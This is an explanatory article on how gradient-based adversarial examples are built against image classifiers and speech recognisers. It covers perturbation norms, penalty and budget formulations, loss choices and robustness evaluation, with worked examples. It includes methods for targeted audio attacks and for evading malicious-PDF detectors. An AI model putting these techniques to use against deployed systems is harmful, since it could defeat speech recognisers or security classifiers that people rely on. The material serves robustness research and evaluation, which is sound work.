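# Gradient-based generation of adversarial examples and the role of the max-norm

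## What is an adversarial example, and what is needed to search for one with gradients?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that an attacker has changed slightly so that the model gives a wrong answer. The change is often too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that an image classifier labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a faint pattern, multiplied by 0.005, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence. The pattern looks like static, but an attacker computes it from the model. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) changed recordings almost inaudibly so that DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text neural network, transcribed each one as a phrase they had chosen.

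Attackers usually find the change by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. They compute how an error measure responds to small adjustments to the input, adjust the input slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeat. They also limit the size of the change, most often by its max-norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel or audio sample.

An attacker adds a change δ (delta), called the perturbation, to the original input x, so the model receives x + δ. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) count x + δ as an adversarial example if it lies within a small distance ε (epsilon) of x and the model misclassifies it. The distance ε is the attacker's budget. Many papers also require that the model classified x correctly. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true answer. For images,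 the file format partly supports this assumption. An 8-bit image discards detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a classifier should not react to anything smaller.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular answer that the attacker chose in advance, which is harder. In speech recognition, only targeted attacks matter much. As Carlini and Wagner remark, an attacker gains little by getting a recogniser to write "test sentense" for "test sentence". They counted an attack as successful only when the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly.

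Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, the numbers set by training. In a black-box attack, the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and look at the outputs. White-box access is a generous assumption, and audio attacks face a further difficulty outside the laboratory. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports that perturbations that work with full model access often fail once someone plays the audio over the air. Researchers still assume white-box access because it gives the worst case. A model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, but one that withstands every black-box attack may still fail against a white-box one. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule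 in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows how it works.

### Inputs as vectors, and the size of a change

A gradient search treats the input as a vector, a list of numbers called coordinates. A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image is a list of 784 brightness values, and a colour image has three values per pixel. Some papers scale brightness to between 0 and 1, and others keep the range 0 to 255. One 8-bit step is 1/255 on the first scale and 1 on the second, so readers need to know the scale to interpret a budget.

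Sampling turns sound into a vector. In the format that Carlini and Wagner use, each second of a recording has 16,000 samples, and each sample is a signed 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767. A five-second clip is therefore a vector of 80,000 numbers. The perturbation δ is another vector of the same length, and the attacker can choose each of its numbers separately.

To say that δ is small, we need a single number for its size. Four measures are in common use, and they can give quite different results. For the perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0, 12), the values are as follows.

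| Norm | How to compute it | Value for (3, −4, 0, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of coordinates that change at all | 3 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 + 0 + 12 = 19 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of the squared changes | √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13 |
| max-norm (ℓ∞) | largest absolute change | 12 |

(Strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling δ leaves it unchanged, but the name has stuck.)

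The max-norm of a vector is the largest absolute value among its coordinates. The vector (12, 12, 12, 12) has a max-norm of 12, an ℓ1 norm of 48 and an ℓ2 norm of 24. An attacker limited to a max-norm of 12 can therefore change every coordinate by 12, whereas one limited to an ℓ2 norm of 13 must choose how to distribute the change among the coordinates. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for ℓ0, ℓ2 and the max-norm. They declined to say which norm was best because, they argued, none of them measures human perception perfectly.

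### The loss that the attack minimises

Gradient descent needs a number to push down. A classifier first computes one score per possible answer; these scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of (2, 1, 0) become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss for an answer t with probability pₜ is −log pₜ, which is near zero when pₜ is close to one and grows without limit as pₜ approaches zero. Here the loss is 0.41 for the first answer and 2.41 for the third. An attacker who wants the model to give the third answer tries to lower that answer's loss.

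The symbol ℓ without a subscript stands for the task loss, which the attack minimises. It is low when the model gives the output the attacker wants. For a targeted attack on a classifier, ℓ can be the cross-entropy of the target answer. An untargeted attack has no target, so it maximises the loss on the correct answer, which is the same as minimising its negative. Some papers maximise a loss and others minimise one, so their formulas differ in sign. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, adds a multiple of the gradient's sign because it increases the loss on the correct answer; the targeted version subtracts it.

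### Differentiating with respect to the input

Training uses gradients to adjust the weights while the data stay fixed. An attack uses the same calculus to adjust the input instead, with the weights held fixed.

A model with two inputs and two weights is enough to see it. Let the probability of the answer the attacker wants be p = σ(w·x), where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is ℓ = −log p. It has two gradients:

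- with respect to the weights: −(1 − p)·x
- with respect to the input: −(1 − p)·w

Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and an attack uses the gradient with respect to the input. Suppose w = (2, −1) and x = (0.5, 1). Then w·x = 0, p = 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The gradient with respect to the input is (−1, 0.5). Subtracting a tenth of this gradient from x gives (0.6, 0.95), which raises p to 0.562 and lowers the loss to 0.576 without changing the weights.

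Deep networks need more bookkeeping. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues wrote out the chain for a network with one hidden layer. Call the output g, the activations of the hidden units aₖ, the weights from the input to the hidden units vₖᵢ and the weights from the hidden units to the output wₖ. With sigmoid units throughout, the derivative of the output with respect to input coordinate i is

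∂g/∂xᵢ = g(1 − g) · Σₖ wₖ aₖ(1 − aₖ) vₖᵢ

Every quantity on the right-hand side is a weight or an activation, and a white-box attacker can read them all. Software computes such products by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works back through the layers. One backward pass yields the derivatives for all 80,000 samples of a five-second clip. To get the same information without gradients, an attacker would have to change each sample slightly in turn and run the model 80,000 times.

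The chain rule multiplies one derivative for each operation between the input and the loss, so every operation needs a usable derivative. In DeepSpeech, a preprocessing step converts short frames of the waveform into frequency features, which pass through a neural network whose output is used to compute the loss. Carlini and Wagner had to differentiate through the preprocessing too, which earlier researchers had found difficult. If they had computed gradients only back to the frequency features, they would have known how to change the features but had no direct way to find a waveform that produces the changed features.

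The attacker cannot get a useful gradient from the final transcript because it is discrete. A tiny change to the audio nearly always leaves the transcript unchanged and occasionally makes it jump to different text, so its derivative is zero wherever it exists. The attacker therefore measures the loss one step earlier, on the probabilities that the software uses to produce the transcript. Isolated kinks in a function do no harm, and Biggio and colleagues require only that the score be differentiable almost everywhere. Attacking models built from hard yes-or-no splits, such as decision trees, requires other methods or a differentiable substitute that the attacker trains to imitate them.

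A derivative can also exist but be too small to be useful. In the formula above, the factor g(1 − g) is about 0.001 when g is 0.999, so the search has very little gradient to follow when the network is very confident.

### Where the method came from

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. In 2004, researchers showed that spammers could get past linear spam filters by changing a few well-chosen words. A linear filter gives each word a fixed weight, so an attacker could start with the words that had the greatest weight. Nonlinear models don't give each word a single fixed weight, and some researchers came to think these models were safer.

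Biggio and colleagues used the gradient instead of the list. They minimised the classifier's score for "malicious" within a set distance of the original input, and whenever a step left the permitted region, they moved the point back to its edge. On handwritten digits, they made a classifier label a "3" as a "7" under an ℓ1 limit of 5,000 grey levels in total, though the altered digit looked only slightly like a 7. They then attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. They only added keywords, because removing content from a PDF tends to break it. Five to ten additions almost always evaded a linear detector.

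Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, arrived at gradient-based attacks independently and for a different purpose. According to Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, they wanted to understand what deep image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's classification, using a loss that penalized the size of the change. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible. Szegedy and colleagues named the altered images "adversarial examples". In their tests on handwritten digits, the network misclassified every digit with a crafted perturbation, but still classified about half correctly under much larger random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues later explained the difference. Random noise with an average of zero has, on average, no component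 along any fixed direction, so its effects on the model tend to cancel, whereas the gradient gives a direction in which they add up.

### Why researchers attack models, and what a failed attack is worth

Some of this work is ordinary security research, meant to find vulnerabilities before criminals do. Carlini and colleagues give two other reasons to search for adversarial examples. One is to compare machines with people, since small perturbations can reduce a model's accuracy from superhuman to the level of guessing. The other is to find rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a directed search may find one quickly.

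The usual score is robust accuracy, which *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) defines as the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly when the attacker may use any perturbation within the budget. An attack can only give an upper bound on this number. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, and an attack finds working perturbations for 60 of the 90. Robust accuracy is then at most 30%, and may well be lower, because a better attack could break some of the remaining 30. A lower bound requires a proof that no perturbation within the budget works, which is much harder to obtain.

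An attack only puts an upper bound on a model's robustness, and the gap between that bound and the true robustness has misled people more than once. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a nonlinear detector of malicious PDFs and attacked it in the most aggressive way they could devise. The attack succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack had suited linear models, and when Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient method, nonlinear detectors proved vulnerable too. Similarly, defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger attacks, which succeeded on every image they tried.

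Vanishing gradients often make a model look more robust than it is. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers, because their scores were nearly flat over large regions and the descent stopped after a few steps. The search began to succeed when the researchers added a term that drew it towards legitimate files. Carlini and colleagues warn that some defences also make gradients vanish, and that adversarial examples still exist when the search stalls.

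A single failed attack therefore does not prove that a model is robust. Repeated failures can be evidence of robustness if the attackers have adapted their methods to the defence and tried hard to break it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to test the attack itself. Researchers alter the defended model so that adversarial examples are guaranteed to exist within the budget, then run the same attack again. If the attack still finds none, its failure against the original model is not evidence that the original model is robust.

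## How is the search written as an optimisation problem?

Ideally, the attacker wants the smallest change that makes the model give the chosen output. Write f for the model and y for the chosen output, which in speech recognition is a transcript. The ideal problem is then:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = y, with x + δ a valid input

Szegedy and colleagues posed it this way for images, with the ℓ2 norm as the measure of size. Like the final transcript, the condition f(x + δ) = y gives gradient descent nothing to follow. A number that changes smoothly can replace it, as a very small classifier shows. The classifier has two input coordinates, and its score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the target by a margin of

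2 + 3δ₁ + δ₂

The attack succeeds when the margin falls to zero. A tie counts as a success to keep the arithmetic simple. With no perturbation, the margin is 2, so the attack fails. The margin falls fastest in the direction −(3, 1).

For this classifier, the smallest successful perturbation can be found geometrically. Successful perturbations lie on or beyond the line 3δ₁ + δ₂ = −2, and the point on that line nearest to the origin is (−0.6, −0.2), with an ℓ2 norm of 0.63. A deep network has no such formula for the smallest perturbation. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, point out that its success condition is non-convex as well as non-differentiable, so a point halfway between two successful perturbations may fail. Some attacks treat the network as linear around the current point, move to the nearest boundary of that approximation and repeat, but most replace the success condition with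 a loss.

### The penalty form

The penalty form drops the condition and adds the task loss to the size:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · ℓ(f(x + δ), y)

The constant c weights the loss relative to the size of the perturbation. If c is tiny, the optimal solution leaves the input almost unchanged and the attack fails.

For the small classifier, the size can be the squared ℓ2 norm and the loss can be max(margin, 0), which is zero once the attack succeeds. While the margin is positive, the gradient of the sum is 2δ + c(3, 1), which vanishes at δ = −(c/2)(3, 1), where the margin is 2 − 5c. With c = 0.2, the minimum is at (−0.3, −0.1), the margin is 1 and the attack fails. With c = 0.4, the minimum is at (−0.6, −0.2), the exact solution of the ideal problem. It stays there for every larger c, because the loss is already zero and moving further would only increase the size.

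Cross-entropy, by contrast, never reaches zero. With two possible answers, the target's cross-entropy is log(1 + exp(margin)), which keeps falling however far the perturbation goes past the boundary. The table compares the minima of the two losses.

| c | Margin, clipped loss | ℓ2 norm, clipped loss | Margin, cross-entropy | ℓ2 norm, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.23 | 0.24 |
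| 0.4 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.63 | −0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.63 | −2.15 | 1.31 |

With cross-entropy, only c = 0.8 gives the smallest successful perturbation. At c = 8 the perturbation is twice as large as it needs to be. An attacker who uses such a loss therefore has to look for the smallest c that works.

Szegedy and colleagues used cross-entropy, but they multiplied the perturbation's size by the constant, minimising c‖δ‖ plus the loss. A small c therefore permits a large perturbation, the reverse of its effect when it multiplies the loss. They write that they searched for the minimum c that worked, but in this formula the largest c that works gives the smallest perturbation. Their perturbations made an image network label photographs of other things as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. Carlini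 and Wagner multiplied the loss by c instead, and most later work follows them.

### Searching for c

A search over c is still useful with the clipped loss. Any c above 0.4 gives the same minimum, but a large c makes it harder for gradient descent to reach it. Suppose c = 100 and each step subtracts 0.01 times the gradient. The first step goes from the origin to (−3, −1), five times too far. The loss is now zero, so only the size term acts, and it shrinks the perturbation by 2% per step. After 80 steps the perturbation is back inside the boundary, where the loss term returns and the next step pushes it out again. On a deep network, the first jump may also land in a region where a much larger perturbation is a local minimum. Carlini and Wagner describe such early steps as overly greedy, because they reduce the loss as fast as possible regardless of the perturbation's size.

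To see how much c matters, they attacked a classifier of handwritten digits using values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. In 70% of cases, the smallest c that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one the same search found with any c. In 98% of cases, it was within 30%. These figures don't measure how close the attack came to the smallest perturbation that exists.

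The search takes a lot of computation. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they ran 20 rounds of binary search over c for each example, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round. No single value of c works well for all inputs. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on handwritten digits and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. Models trained on adversarial examples often needed a higher c.

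### Are the constrained and penalty forms equivalent?

Carlini and Wagner say the two forms are equivalent in the sense that they have the same optimal solution for some c > 0. For the small classifier with the clipped loss, the solutions match for every c ≥ 0.4. For a deep network, whether they match depends on the loss.

Part of the claim holds for any model. Everett (1963), in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, showed that a solution found with such weights always solves some constrained problem. Suppose δ* minimises size plus c times loss. Then any smaller perturbation must have a higher loss, because otherwise its sum would be lower than that of δ*. The argument doesn't require convexity or derivatives.

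However, δ* may not have the loss that the attacker was aiming for. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, note that in many practical problems no weight leads to the chosen level. Convexity, with some mild extra conditions, guarantees that one exists. Suppose an attacker has only three options:

- no change, with size 0 and loss 10
- perturbation A, with size 4 and loss 6
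- perturbation B, with size 5 and loss 0

Suppose also that the attack succeeds once the loss is 6 or less, so A is the smallest successful change. The sums are 10c for no change, 4 + 6c for A and 5 for B. A's sum is lower than the sum for no change only if c is above 1, and lower than B's only if c is below 1/6, so no value of c selects A. As c increases, the minimum of the penalty form moves directly from no change to B. If the attacker instead subtracts 6 from the loss and replaces any negative result with zero, the sums become 4c, 4 and 5, and A has the lowest sum for every c above 1.

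This repair works under a condition that Jiao, Phạm and Nguyen (2025), in *Exact penalty functions in optimization with unbounded constraint sets*, state exactly. The loss must be zero when the attack succeeds and positive when it fails. Let s* be the smallest successful size. The two forms share their global minima for all c above some c* if

c* · loss(δ) ≥ s* − size(δ) for every δ

The inequality means that for every failed perturbation smaller than s*, c* times its loss must be at least the difference between s* and its size. For the small classifier, s* is 0.4 (the square of 0.63), and the smallest c* that satisfies the inequality is also 0.4. The theorem does not depend on convexity.

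The condition fails if the loss flattens out too quickly near the boundary. If the clipped margin is squared, the minimum of the sum has a margin of 2/(1 + 10c), which is positive for every c, so the attack gets closer to the boundary as c grows but never reaches it. Carlini and Wagner's preferred loss is the unsquared amount by which the highest other logit exceeds the target's, cut off at zero. They mostly attacked networks built from ReLU units, which output max(z, 0). The logits of such a network consist of finitely many linear pieces, so this loss cannot flatten out as it approaches zero, and over the bounded set of valid images a large enough c exists whenever some perturbation succeeds. Their statement is therefore right for these networks and this loss, but it can be wrong for cross-entropy.

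Even then, it concerns global minima, and gradient descent on a deep network may stop at a local one. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that their penalty method would be exact for convex losses but was only an approximation for neural networks. Carlini and Wagner started the descent from several random points near the original image to reduce the risk of getting stuck in a local minimum. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, add that a penalty method may return a perturbation that doesn't satisfy the success condition. So the size an attack reports is an upper bound on the smallest successful size, provided someone has checked that the perturbation works.

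Other methods avoid a separate search by adjusting the weight during the descent. Matyasko and Chau treat the weight as a second variable and update it together with δ. In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) raise the weight while the attack is failing and lower it once it succeeds. Methods like theirs combine a linear term in the constraint with a further penalty, often a squared one. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) uses another method of this kind to look for one perturbation that works on a whole set of inputs.

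For the small classifier, the squared penalty alone never brought the minimum to the boundary. Adding 0.4 times the margin puts it exactly there, whatever the weight of the squared term. The attacker can find the 0.4 by starting with a linear weight of 0 and a squared weight of 1, then adding twice the remaining margin to the linear weight after each minimisation. The linear weight rises to 0.364, then 0.397, and continues towards 0.4. On real networks the weight can spike, so Rony and colleagues smooth it with a moving average. For one handwritten digit, smoothing cut the ℓ2 norm of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

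### The budget form and the combined form

The budget form turns the problem round. It fixes the largest size allowed and looks for the lowest loss:

minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit now applies only to δ, and the model appears only in the loss, where the attacker can use gradients. If a step takes δ outside the budget, the attacker moves it back to the nearest allowed point, which is easy to compute for the common norms. The budget ε is also easy to interpret because it is in units of brightness or sample value, whereas the right c depends on the model, the input and the scale of the loss.

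For the small classifier with an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best perturbation points along −(3, 1) and uses the whole budget, which reduces the margin to 2 − √10·ε. With a budget of 0.5, the margin is 0.42 and the attack fails. With a budget of 1, it is −1.16 and the attack succeeds. Maximising cross-entropy can't make the perturbation too large, because the budget caps its size. Any budget left after the label changes goes towards making the model more confident in the wrong answer.

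An attacker who wants a small perturbation can adjust ε during the descent. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues shrink the allowed ℓ2 norm by a fixed percentage whenever the current perturbation succeeds and enlarge it whenever the perturbation fails. In the small example, a perturbation of norm 1 succeeds. Nine cuts of 5% bring the norm just below 0.632, where the perturbation fails, and the norm then stays close to that value. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset, their attack found smaller perturbations than Carlini and Wagner's and took less than 10 minutes, compared with more than 35 hours.

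A more general version has both a penalty and a limit. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, give it as the typical form of the problem:

minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), y) + α · ‖δ‖ such that ‖δ‖ < ε

They note that some formulations set α to zero, which leaves the budget form. Removing the limit ε instead gives the penalty form, where α corresponds to 1/c. Raising α, like lowering c, therefore favours smaller perturbations over a successful attack.

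*Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses the envelope theorem from economics to show that α, the weight on the size, equals the rate at which the best reachable loss changes with the budget. At the boundary of the small classifier, the margin falls at a rate of 2.5 per unit of squared ℓ2 norm, so the matching α is 2.5, or 1/0.4.

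In the combined form, ε limits the size of the perturbation and α sets the weight of the penalty on size within that limit. For the small classifier with the clipped loss, we can measure size by the squared norm in the penalty and by the plain norm in the limit. If ε = 1 and α = 0, every successful perturbation within the limit has a loss of zero, so all of them are equally good solutions, whatever their size. With the same ε and α = 1, the only minimum is (−0.6, −0.2). If ε = 0.5, the attack fails for every value of α.

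Qin and colleagues used the two constants one after the other to attack Lingvo, a speech recogniser, because it was hard to fool the recogniser and push a large perturbation below the threshold of hearing at the same time. They began with α = 0 and a max-norm budget that they gradually reduced. Then they removed the budget and added a penalty on the part of the perturbation that a listener might hear. They started α at 0.05. Every 20 steps they raised it if the attack was succeeding, and every 50 steps they lowered it if the attack was failing. Gradient descent works badly when the penalty is the max-norm itself, because the max-norm's gradient usually acts on only the largest coordinate.

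### Keeping the input valid

The altered input must also be a valid image or recording, so every pixel or audio sample has to stay within the range its format allows. For the images below, that range is 0 to 1. Optimisation researchers call this limit a box constraint.

Limiting the input to a valid range can change which perturbation is best. Suppose the small classifier's input is x = (0.5, 0.8) and both coordinates must stay between 0 and 1. The perturbation (−0.6, −0.2) would lower the first coordinate to −0.1. Clipping that coordinate to 0 after the search leaves a perturbation of (−0.5, −0.2) and a margin of 0.3, so the attack fails. The best valid perturbation is (−0.5, −0.5), which lowers the second coordinate further because the first can't go below 0. The smallest c that works also rises, from 0.4 to 1. An attacker therefore has to enforce the range during the search.

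Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep x + δ within the valid range. The simplest is to clip it after every step. This works well with plain gradient descent but can disrupt optimisers with momentum, because part of each step carries over into the next without being adjusted for the clipping.

Another way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 is to put the clipping inside the loss, so that δ can take any value but the model receives only the clipped input. The optimiser can then update δ without interruption, but it can get stuck. If δ adds 0.1 to a pixel at 0.95, the result is 1.05, which is clipped to 1. A slightly smaller change would still give 1, so the derivative of the loss with respect to that change is zero, and the gradient doesn't show that a much smaller change might help.

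They also tried a change of variables. The attacker searches over a new variable w, with no limits on it, and sets

δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1) − xᵢ

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel xᵢ + δᵢ lies between 0 and 1. The function is smooth, so there are no completely flat regions, though progress is slow when a pixel is near 0 or 1. A small change in w moves a pixel at 0.99 about 25 times less than a pixel at 0.5.

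On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets and the logit loss, all three methods succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 distortion was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 3.47 with the change of variables and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. The choice between the first two made little difference, but clipping inside the loss made the perturbations about a fifth larger.

In the budget form, δ has to satisfy both the budget and the box. This is easy for the max-norm, because both constraints limit each coordinate separately. A pixel at 0.98 with a budget of 0.03 can change by anything from −0.03 to +0.02. Liang and colleagues prove that clipping to the budget and then to the box, or in the opposite order, gives the nearest allowed point. With the ℓ2 norm, the same two steps give an allowed point, but not always the nearest one.

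For the ℓ1 norm, the shortcut weakens the attack. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the ℓ1 budget is 0.4 and the proposed change is (0.4, 0.2). Moving to the nearest point within the budget gives (0.3, 0.1), and clipping to the valid range then gives (0.1, 0.1), which uses only half the budget. The nearest point that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.2). In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) show that the shortcut keeps the attack from searching part of the allowed set. They computed the exact projection in essentially the same time, which improved the attacks they tested in almost all cases. Earlier evaluations had therefore overestimated how robust models were to ℓ1 perturbations.

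Image files also store pixel values as whole numbers. Gradient descent needs continuous values, so attackers usually ignore this during the search and round at the end. For an 8-bit image, rounding moves each pixel by at most half a step, or about 0.002 on the 0 to 1 scale. This matters most for attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, because they stop right at the boundary. If the small classifier's coordinates could change only in steps of 0.25, (−0.6, −0.2) would round to (−0.5, −0.25), where the margin would be 0.25 and the attack would fail. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes how rounding can undo both targeted and untargeted attacks.

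Carlini and Wagner repaired such cases by searching nearby whole-number images, changing one pixel at a time. In the example, one more step in the second coordinate gives (−0.5, −0.5) and a margin of zero. The repair never failed in their experiments, and they counted an attack as successful only if it still worked after rounding. They add that rounding rarely matters for cruder attacks that change each pixel by 10% of the range.

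### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

All these forms trade the loss against the size of the perturbation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) treats the attack as a problem with two objectives, in which the attacker minimises both the loss and the perturbation size, and divides attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack chooses ε and looks for the lowest loss within it. A minimum-norm attack requires success and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it. For the small classifier with the ℓ2 norm, the trade-off is the line margin = 2 − 3.16ε. A fixed-budget attack picks ε and finds the margin, while a minimum-norm attack sets the margin to zero and finds ε = 0.63.

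Researchers report the success rate at the chosen ε for a fixed-budget attack, and the mean or median perturbation size for a minimum-norm attack. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for five images have sizes 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. A perfect fixed-budget attack with ε = 0.5 succeeds on three of the five, a rate of 60%, but this result doesn't show whether the other two images would need a budget of 0.51 or 5. A perfect minimum-norm attack finds all five sizes, from which we can calculate the success rate at every budget. For this reason, Liang and colleagues argue that researchers should measure the smallest successful size for each input, and that robust accuracy at one preset budget is often a poor measure of robustness.

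Rony, Granger and colleagues observe that solving the minimum-norm problem amounts to solving the fixed-budget problem for every ε, which makes it more general but also harder. A fixed-budget attack doesn't have to search for c, and it can stop at the first success if that is all the attacker wants, but it needs a new run for each budget. To compare the two families fairly, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy against ε for each attack and measure the area under the curve. A smaller area means the attack succeeds with smaller perturbations.

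## Which loss should the search minimise?

Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks both need a loss to minimise. An attacker can use any function that falls as the classifier gets closer to giving the answer the attacker wants. Cross-entropy is the obvious candidate, since developers train most classifiers with it. A poor choice of loss can make a vulnerable model look robust. This section covers losses for classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed list. Speech recognisers output whole transcripts, so attacks on them use a different loss, called CTC.

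### Cross-entropy, margin and ratio

In the earlier example, the logits (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first answer is correct and the attacker wants the third. The derivative of the target's cross-entropy with respect to each logit is the probability of that logit's answer, with one subtracted for the target, which gives (0.67, 0.24, −0.91). The search therefore favours changes to the input that raise the target's logit and lower the others, especially the correct answer's.

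The margin loss ignores every answer except the target and its strongest rival. With Z for the logits and t for the target, it is

max( (highest Zᵢ with i ≠ t) − Zₜ, −κ )

In the example, the loss is 2 − 0 = 2, and its derivatives with respect to the logits are (1, 0, −1). The constant κ (kappa) sets how confident the wrong answer must be. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the target's logit equals the highest other logit. With κ = 5, it keeps falling until the target's logit is 5 higher, which makes the target at least 148 times as probable as any other answer. Carlini and Wagner normally used κ = 0, but raised it to make examples that also fool a second model, not just the one they attacked. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest other logit, here 2 − 1 = 1, and it is negative when the classifier is wrong.

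Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divided this margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. They called the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. They maximise it, but with the sign reversed so that the attack minimises it, the untargeted version is

(Z of the correct answer − highest other Z) / (highest Z − third-highest Z)

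In the example it is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5. The targeted version uses the correct answer's logit minus the target's as the numerator, and it needs a different denominator. Suppose the logits are (4, 3, 1, 0) and the target is the third answer. The old denominator would give 3/3 = 1, and the ratio would stay at 1 as long as the target remained in third place, so its gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein replaced the third-highest logit in the denominator with the average of the third- and fourth-highest, which gives 3/3.5 = 0.86.

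The ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged but changes the other two losses. The table gives the untargeted version of each loss, with cross-entropy negated so that lower is better for the attacker.

| Loss | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (200, 100, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Negated cross-entropy | −0.41 | about −4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
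| Margin | 1 | 100 |
| Ratio (DLR) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the rescaling, the gradient of cross-entropy is almost zero. The margin's gradient is 100 times larger, so c in the penalty form would have to be 100 times smaller to compensate. The ratio's gradient with respect to the input stays the same.

### A higher cross-entropy can mean a worse attack

The sign of an untargeted margin shows whether the attack has succeeded. Cross-entropy does not show this, because it depends only on the probability of the correct answer and not on whether another answer is more probable. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example with ten possible answers. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.11, one other has 0.09 and the rest have 0.10 each, the cross-entropy is 2.21 but the classifier is still right. If the correct answer has 0.49 and one rival has 0.51, the classifier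 is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first input, which does not fool the classifier.

This also happens on real networks. In *SDM*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show two altered versions of one image, one with a loss of 1.196 that fails and one with a loss of 1.057 that succeeds. On one network trained to resist attacks, they found 190 images on which a cross-entropy attack failed and a margin attack succeeded. The failed versions had the higher cross-entropy, by 0.105 on average. Liu, Hu and colleagues put the share of such cases at 1.5% to 3%.

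This problem affects targeted attacks less. Once the target's cross-entropy falls below log 2 (about 0.69), its probability exceeds one half, so no other answer can be more likely.

### Seven losses compared

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses on 1,000 random instances, combining each loss with each of the three methods of keeping pixels within the valid range. The table shows their results on handwritten digits with random targets and clipping after every step. p is the target's probability, and the average distortion covers only successful attacks.

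| Loss | Success rate | Average ℓ2 distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.11 |
| Margin between probabilities, cut off at zero | 74% | 15.06 |
| Margin between probabilities, smoothed | 74% | 15.84 |
| 0.5 − p, cut off at zero | 71% | 7.60 |
| A logarithmic function of p | 100% | 3.47 |
| Margin between logits, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.41 |
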